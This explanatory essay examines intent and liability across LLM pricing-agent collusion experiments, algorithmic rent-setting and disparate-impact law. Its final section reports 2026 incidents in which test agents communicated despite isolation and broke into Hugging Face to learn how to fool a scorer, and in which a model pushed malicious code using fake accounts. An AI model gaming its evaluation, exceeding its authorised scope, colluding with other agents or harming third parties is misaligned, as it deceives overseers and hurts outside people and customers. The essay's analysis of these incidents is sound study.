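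Other recent experiments show that the effect can weaken easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two identical agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had access to less of the price history than the other. Three identical agents charged 36 per cent more than the competitive price, but five charged only 3 per cent more. Real competitors usually differ, so experiments with two identical agents probably overstate the danger. But a larger and a smaller version of the same model still charged 21 per cent more, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

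Whether prices stay high also depends on how a firm connects the model to its shop. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high, even with identical products, if they read the full price history and set one price each round. Models that worked from summaries and updated their plans only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they competed with each other. A manager might choose the second setup simply because it is cheaper to run.

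### Margins at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany publishes detailed data on petrol prices. No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often each station adjusted its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the middle of 2017.

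Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having a more ambitious manager. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether head office was encouraging it, since a head office's policy has little to do with any one manager. In a summary of the results, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by roughly 15 per cent. An earlier working paper by Assad and the others put the average increase at 9 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent where every station had adopted the software, compared with markets where none had. Margins are a small part of the price of petrol, so the percentage increase in the pump price was much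 smaller.

Two findings fit tacit collusion. First, the software raised margins much less at stations with no competitors. Better demand forecasts should have helped those stations too, so forecasting probably doesn't explain the whole increase elsewhere. Second, in markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise.

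However, nobody outside the industry knows which software each station used. According to the economist Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations had the same supplier, its software may have been setting prices at both, which is different from two independent programs learning to respond to each other.

### Why competition law requires an agreement

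Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against price-fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law similarly covers agreements and "concerted practices". Competitors do not break either law by charging the same high price after watching each other. As *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains, American courts look for "plus factors" that suggest something more than parallel behaviour, such as a firm acting against its own interest.

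There are sensible reasons for this. A café owner can't help seeing the prices in the window across the road, and a judge could hardly order her to ignore them. High prices can also have innocent causes, such as high costs. Clark and Ershov add that when people collude, the rule they follow is in their heads, so authorities have concentrated on what they said to each other. And as long as tacit collusion seemed hard for people to achieve, ignoring it did not appear to cost customers much.

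Some of these reasons are weaker when software sets the prices. An investigator can run a pricing program in a simulated market, make a rival cut its price and see how the program responds, which can't be done with a manager's past decisions. Some economists have therefore suggested banning particular pricing rules, such as those that punish a rival's price cuts. Such a ban would be harder to apply to language models, because the same model may collude with one rival and compete with another.

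Fish and colleagues worry most that several merchants will buy language models in good faith and the models will keep prices high without any merchant planning it. A rule that requires an agreement does not cover this case. Competition law has no general counterpart to disparate impact in discrimination law, so a high price that nobody agreed on is usually legal, however much it costs customers.

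Even a ban on tacit collusion would not prevent some high prices. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise just because one firm's software reacts faster, without either firm punishing the other. If a shop that changes its prices once a week knows that an online rival will match any cut within minutes, it has little to gain from cutting. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) recommends regulating when and how firms set prices, since antitrust law can't solve this problem.

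### RealPage and the landlords

An agreement is easier to allege when competitors all have contracts with the same software company. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. From late 2022, renters across the United States sued it and about 50 of the largest owners and managers of flats, alleging that the software helped landlords to collude. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank sceptical of such claims, distinguishes between the theory that a shared program may recommend the same price to everyone and the theory that rivals use it to pool private information they would not otherwise share.

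No court has decided whether the renters were right, because the defendants settled. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that, according to a filing of 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee has approved the deal. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, puts the fund at $359,925,000. The settlement covers people who paid rent on a property licensed to use the software at any time from 18 October 2018 to 21 November 2025. The defendants also agreed to change their business practices, but deny wrongdoing.

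Governments also brought cases. In November 2025 RealPage settled with the US Justice Department. Its software may no longer use competitors' current private data to recommend rents, but it may still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old. Landlords have settled separately, and Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* describes one of the smaller deals.

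Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on access to data as support for the theory behind the Justice Department's case. The support is indirect, because prices fell in the experiment when one agent had less data than the other, while the settlement restricts data for all of RealPage's customers at once.

### New York and California

Two states have changed their laws so that such cases depend less on finding a secret deal. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It bars landlords from setting rents, knowingly or with reckless disregard, with software that collects data from several landlords and recommends prices to them, even if the landlords never speak to each other.

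California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry but changes less. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was arguably illegal already, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Neither law would clearly apply to two shops whose separate pricing programs had learned to avoid price wars by using only public prices.

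### Once a firm knows what its software does

*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive who, when asked what part the software had played in rising rents, answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." A landlord who heard this could no longer claim to be unaware that the software might raise rents, though the remark doesn't prove that landlords had an agreement, or even that the executive was right.

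Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot whether using it to set prices would lead her to collude, as Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, and the answer is no. When she starts using it, she neither wants nor expects to collude. A year later, her margins have risen, she has read the research, and she knows her main rival uses similar software. If she keeps using the chatbot, she at least foresees that her customers will pay more.

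The shopkeeper probably also intends her customers to pay the higher price, because she makes her extra money only if they do. The bomber who wanted the insurance money, by contrast, would have collected it even if the pilot had survived. But every shopkeeper would like to charge more, and it is normally legal to try, so her intention doesn't distinguish her from an honest competitor. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a company needs an excuse only if it has broken a law.

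At the first step of the counterfactual test, removing the wish to collude changes nothing in these experiments, because nobody had it. But prices might be very different if one firm wanted them low. Harrington quotes the German researchers' finding that, in markets with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. A single station that refused might have kept petrol cheaper for the whole neighbourhood, but it would have given up profit.

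Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran a small test of the second step. He repeated the experiment with the two sets of instructions on another DeepSeek model and found a similar but weaker effect. He then tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging the agents expected damages, which grew with the harm to customers, brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third active seller worked best.

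This result comes from one cheap model in one simulated market, and Keppo and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5-mini, did respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Better instructions may therefore be enough for some models, but a shopkeeper who profits from high prices has little reason to write them unless she expects to pay damages.

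## Laws on AI discrimination that do and do not require intent

Competition law generally allows high prices unless competitors agreed on them, but American discrimination law has sometimes held organisations liable for the effects of their actions, whatever their motive. A health-care algorithm shows why this matters. Many American hospitals offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software to predict which patients will need the help most.

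*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared a widely used program's risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored in the top 3 per cent.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off, they averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off. The researchers calculated that this share would rise to 46.5 per cent if the hospital replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the last patients to qualify from each group were equally ill.

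### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The program's makers had left race out of its data and trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, since sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients had less access to care and cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the hospital read its accurate forecasts of low spending on Black patients as signs of good health.

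This result could have arisen without anyone intending it, since cost is easy to measure and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. The makers could have compared the scores with how ill patients were, as Obermeyer and colleagues later did using ordinary hospital records, so they were arguably negligent. But the program passed the most obvious check, which was whether it predicted costs accurately.

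The researchers also trained new versions on the same data. When a version predicted cost, 14.1 per cent of its highest-risk group was Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, the share was 26.7 per cent. The 26.7 per cent figure is a more realistic guide to what better software could do than the 46.5 per cent, which relies on knowing afterwards who was ill.

The seller repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost. In a test, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent, but the test doesn't show what hospitals later used. Newspapers identified the seller as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, and New York regulators told the group to stop using the program unless it could show that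 the program did not discriminate. Optum replied that the program predicted costs well, as it was supposed to. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient-care tools rely on factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

### How disparate impact works

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a basis for liability. Disparate impact is an unequal burden on a protected group, such as a race or sex. A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to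 discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

An employment case of this kind has three stages. The worker first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity. An unequal result alone is therefore not enough to win. The hospital program would be hard to defend at the third stage, because its critics built an alternative, but this law covers jobs, not medical care.

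### Texas and Colorado, clause by clause

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show such intent, but a prosecutor could still use a disparity alongside other evidence, such as an incriminating email.

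Texas's ban on using AI to discriminate intentionally adds little. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas*, a law firm's briefing, points out that state law already prohibited intentional discrimination. The ban also doesn't cover unintentional bias, although witnesses had warned legislators that unchecked AI systems might "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*.

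The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) did not require intent. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on a protected group, and required developers and deployers (the organisations using a system) to take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of it. The bill covered "high-risk" systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and health care.

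Colorado never enforced this duty. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, called the original "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

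The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the yearly assessments, but keeps most of the rights to notice, correction and review.

| | Texas | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule on discrimination | No intent to discriminate unlawfully | Reasonable care against unlawful treatment or impact | No new rule; existing discrimination law applies |
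| Checks for bias | None | Yearly impact assessment and review | None |
| Notice to the person affected | From government agencies and health-care providers | Before the decision, with reasons after a refusal | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days of a refusal |
| Challenging a decision | No new right | Correction of data; human review if technically feasible | Correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |
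| Enforcement of the act | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The 2026 act also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Under the act, a contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a software company can't use its contracts to shift all the risk to its customers.

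The Texas penalties are $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot correct. But a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, and it has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This defence makes more sense in a law about effects, because a company seldom needs a test to find out what it intended, unless an employee was hiding something.

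### The hospital program under the three acts

In Texas, the hospital and the software company would almost certainly win, because the evidence against them would be a disparate impact, which isn't enough under the act. The hospital would have to tell patients that it used AI in their care, but not how the program ranked them or whether it ranked Black patients too low.

The case would be harder if the hospital had read the 2019 study and kept using the program unchanged, because it would then foresee the harm without aiming at it. The Texas act does not define intent. But in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose under the Constitution means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A Texas court that borrowed this definition would probably still side with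 the hospital, though it might treat the hospital's refusal to adopt a cheap remedy as some evidence of intent.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required much more. Choosing patients for extra care affects their access to health services, so the program would probably have counted as high-risk. The act exempted health-care recommendations only if they were not high-risk. The hospital would have had to assess the program every year, and after 2019 an assessment that ignored the problem with cost data could hardly have counted as reasonable care.

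It is less clear whether Colorado could have punished the hospital, because the definition includes the word "unlawful". The attorney general would have needed another law that made this disparity illegal. The hospital would probably still have had to look for the bias and deal with it.

The 2026 act exempts most health-care providers and their contractors from nearly all its duties, except in employment decisions. The hospital would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. A patient could still sue under existing state law, but she would first have to suspect that a program had ranked her too low for help she might never have heard of.

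### The federal retreat

The other laws that Colorado's definition depended on have been getting weaker. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The consumer finance regulator stopped using it in lending cases in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports.

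On 24 July 2026, the federal health department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. This change matters most for the hospital. Title VI bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which nearly every hospital does. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under such rules, so only the government could enforce them.

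The government says it is returning to what the statutes originally meant. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), which made the same change in June, also cited constitutional concerns and the cost of compliance. The Justice Department goes further, arguing that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, partly because it may push employers to consider race to avoid being sued, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). In the department's view, a disparity may serve only as evidence of intentional discrimination. A former EEOC administrative judge told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the executive order violated federal law.

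The president cannot repeal a statute, and Congress has not changed the employment law it passed in 1991. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes that disparate impact also remains in state and local law. In practice, enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important of these lawsuits over AI is against Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. The May 2025 *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes four more plaintiffs, all over 40, who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. The order let other applicants over 40 join the age claim,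 and more than 15,000 have done so.

According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Mobley's federal claims went ahead on the basis of disparate impact after two rounds of motions to dismiss. Those claims would probably fail if federal law required intent. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law, ruling that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers were liable.

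On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to the nearly 500 that had not.

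That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The useful figure would be how often each group of employers rejected older applicants compared with younger ones. The plaintiffs have to produce that figure, but they can't without the applicants' ages. Under disparate impact, they don't have to prove that Workday intended to discriminate, but they still have to prove that its software caused a disparity. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

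### The case for requiring intent

A company can know what it is trying to do before it switches a system on, but it can't know how the results will differ by race until it has some, and even then it may not know which comparison a court will use. The hospital program, for example, treated both groups alike when judged by the accuracy of its cost forecasts, and the problem appeared only when the comparison was with illness. A law gives people little fair notice if it punishes them for failing a test they could not have identified in advance.

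A more ordinary objection is that yearly assessments take time and expert staff, even though most of the systems that companies assess may turn out to be harmless. To reduce this burden, Colorado's 2024 act excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments.

Supporters of an intent standard also argue that companies should not be liable for differences they did not cause. Applicants have different schooling and work histories, some of which reflect earlier discrimination by others. An employer that ranks everyone by relevant experience may get unequal results for that reason alone. The law professor Gail Heriot has argued that nearly every hiring criterion favours some group, so disparate impact liability makes almost everything presumptively illegal and leaves officials to decide whom to pursue.

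The fear that employers will respond by considering race has some basis too. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because so few Black candidates had scored high enough for promotion and the city expected them to sue. Candidates who had done well then sued the city. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

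These are good reasons not to punish a company for every disparity, but the three-stage test already allows for many of them, since an employer can defend a practice its business needs. The argument about notice also gets weaker over time. It applies much better to a hospital that bought the program in 2015 than to one that kept it after the study came out. A law that required companies to look for bias and gave them time to correct it would answer much of the complaint without requiring proof of motive.

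### Young's account of structural injustice

The practical argument against an intent standard is that intent is hard to prove, as the dispute over Robert Moses's bridges shows. It is even harder to prove with software, because a developer can leave race out of the data but include postcodes that reveal much the same thing, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether the developer meant them to stand in for race. An intent standard also gives companies a reason not to measure their results by race, since the measurements could be used as evidence against them.

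There is also a moral argument that the harm doesn't depend on anyone's motive. A Black patient who misses out on a nurse's help is harmed even if the programmer meant well. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) developed the fullest version of this argument in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, an invented single mother whose landlord is selling her building to a developer. The only flats Sandy can afford are far from the bus routes to her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat, but its landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness.

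Nobody in the story breaks the law or treats Sandy badly, and the letting agents are polite and try to help. Young still thinks Sandy suffers an injustice. Many people following accepted rules for their own reasons have produced a housing market in which large numbers of people risk losing their homes while others have plenty of choice. Young calls this structural injustice, and distinguishes it from wrongs by individuals and from deliberately unjust policies.

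The hospital program fits this account well. If its designers had cared more about Black patients, they might still have chosen cost as the target, because it was convenient and passed the obvious check. A rule requiring them to compare patients' scores with how sick they were would have exposed the bias. Equal spending on equally sick patients would have largely prevented it, because the program's ranking reflected the gap in spending. But no software company could have closed that gap, which insurers, employers, doctors and housing patterns had produced over many years.

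However, Young's account does not directly support disparate-impact lawsuits, because she thought that blame and legal liability suit cases where someone can trace a harm to a particular wrongdoer. For structural injustice she proposed a forward-looking responsibility shared by everyone who takes part in the process. They meet it by working together to change the process, and those with more power over it, or more to gain from it, should do more. This supports something like Colorado's duty to assess and repair a system better than it supports holding one hospital liable for the effects of a whole country's history.

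The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a problem with this idea in her foreword to Young's book. If responsibility concerns only what people should do in the future, those who ignore it this year can't be blamed next year for having done so, and they never have to answer for anything. Nussbaum concluded that someone who has such a responsibility and fails to act on it does deserve blame. On her view, a hospital that bought the program in 2015 may have done nothing wrong, but one that knew of the 2019 study and kept the program unchanged would deserve blame, even if it never wanted Black patients to get less care.

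## AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026 and what they were trying to do

The hospital program ranked patients badly without pursuing any goal. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, raise the question of what they were trying to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The same month, during a British government test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. If these models had bad aims of their own, the incidents are cases of misalignment, where the bad intentions are the AI's.

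### What OpenAI's agents were after

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

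In the test, each agent received a program with a known flaw and instructions to retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that flaw. METR cites an estimate that the task was unintentionally impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

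Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without using the flaw. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the data the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the data they already had.

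METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment. Most gave several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
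| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. So OpenAI's first account was partly right, although many agents were already confident that their task had no solution to steal.

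### How good is the evidence of motive?

METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning each agent wrote for itself as it worked. Few investigators of human conduct have records like these. Robert Caro, for example, had to rely on one aide's memory of what Robert Moses had said some forty years earlier.

Written reasoning can still mislead. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then favoured "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An agent's stated reason for joining the attack may also leave out what led it to join.

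METR also had far too much text for three people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved, to read most of it. The investigators found that the model made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not have time to check the table's classifications in detail, and they could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind the other 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the dates they covered and could redact the report. METR says it knows of no important redactions beyond those it marked.

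The agents' actions support the main finding even without the agents' explanations. They spent days making their cheating look legitimate to a scorer when they already had the answers, which would be odd if they only wanted answers. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people.

### Did the agents have a bad intention?

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

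But nothing METR found suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. They intended the break-in as a means to passing a test, as the aeroplane bomber intended the explosion, and at most foresaw any harm to the company. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to take a step that could have shut down the company's machines, but it kept using the access it had stolen. The agents' conduct fits "bad intention" in the sense of aiming to do something one recognises as forbidden, but not in the sense of malice.

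The aim of passing their own tests does not fully explain the agents' behavior either, because some gave up their chance of passing to run risky experiments that could only help other agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might have produced this behavior, but investigating that was outside METR's remit.

At the first step of the counterfactual test, changing one agent's aim would not have stopped the attack. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part, and the others continued without it. However, nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, so different training could have changed hundreds of them at once, which nobody could do with the generals of 1914. At the second step, effective isolation would probably have prevented the attack even if every agent still wanted to cheat. Telling the agents how OpenAI would score the test might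 also have prevented it, provided they believed what they were told.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the "personas"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

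In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, it was mistaken about the facts and did not necessarily have a bad aim. In August, AISI wrote that it was not yet certain how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. They stopped the model just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet connection was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within the rules and whether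 it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would do harm, but after all 16 it still attacked in every sample.

An honest mistake about the maintainer can't easily explain this, since correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. But the replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been right. The researchers left out another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from this experiment because it voiced that suspicion too often for them to trust the results.

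### Saying one thing and doing another

The model's answers to direct questions show that it could work out that the attack was harmful, but not that it did so while attacking. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A person who never thinks about the victim may be reckless or negligent but isn't aiming to hurt anyone.

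Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model had learned to behave differently in the two situations, and its answers were not a cover for a hidden plan. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

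The most incriminating evidence is how bad the model's excuses were. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Careless errors should have supported both conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. Courts apply a similar idea to people, called wilful blindness, and often treat someone who avoids learning an awkward fact as if they had known it.

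Another result is evidence against a fixed wish to attack. When the researchers also added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition affected the model's behavior much more than the facts that would have justified it. The researchers are right to find those three attacks worrying, but a model determined to harm the maintainer would presumably have ignored the order more often.

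Newer models behaved better. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 produced no attacks for the researchers to analyse. It also wrote more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain the lack of attacks. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test. These results are weak evidence that the newer models have better aims, because they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

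Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which an innocent mistake is more plausible. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online, and the models got into real companies' systems. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

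### Three ways to ascribe an intention to a model

Whether any of these models literally intended anything depends partly on what an intention is. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) argued that we can explain a system's behaviour by studying its physics, by considering what its designers built it to do, or by taking the "intentional stance". To take this stance is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. People playing against a chess computer do this when they expect it to protect its queen. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides is needed.

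By Dennett's standard, OpenAI's agents had intentions, because assuming that they wanted to pass and believed the scorer was strict makes sense of days of otherwise pointless work. Mythos 5 is a harder case, because the beliefs that predict its answers don't predict its actions. Dennett's method assumes a fairly rational agent, and when a system contradicts itself this badly, there may be no correct answer about what it believed.

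Other philosophers think that whether a system has intentions depends on what is inside it. John Searle held that a computer manipulating symbols only behaves as if it understood or wanted things. A less demanding view requires only an internal representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour. Researchers could test for that by finding the representation, altering it and checking whether the behaviour changes. METR and AISI worked from what the models wrote and did, so on this view their findings don't settle whether the models had intentions. The usual objection is that we ascribe intentions to other people without examining their brains, but other people are built like us and language models aren't.

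A third option is to treat talk of wanting as shorthand for the effects of training. Gardeners say that a plant "wants" light, and nobody thinks they mean it has desires. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "believes" and "knows" encourage people to forget how differently these systems work from us. Read as shorthand, "the agents wanted to pass" means roughly that training had reinforced whatever led to passing scores. This reading is useful because it identifies something a developer can change.

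But explaining agents' behavior by their training is a poor substitute for the intentional stance when predicting what agents will do next. One can infer little about Hugging Face from "training reinforced high scores" without also knowing what the agents believed about the scorer. A history of training also doesn't show that an intention is unreal, since human wants have causes too.

Developers trying to prevent another attack would want to stop rewarding successful cheating whichever of these views is right. The choice between them matters more for blame, because it makes little sense to condemn a model if its "intention" is only a figure of speech.

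### What the setting contributed

Both incidents also had causes outside the models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many with impossible tasks, and connected them to a shared service that did not keep its users apart. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI accepted its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

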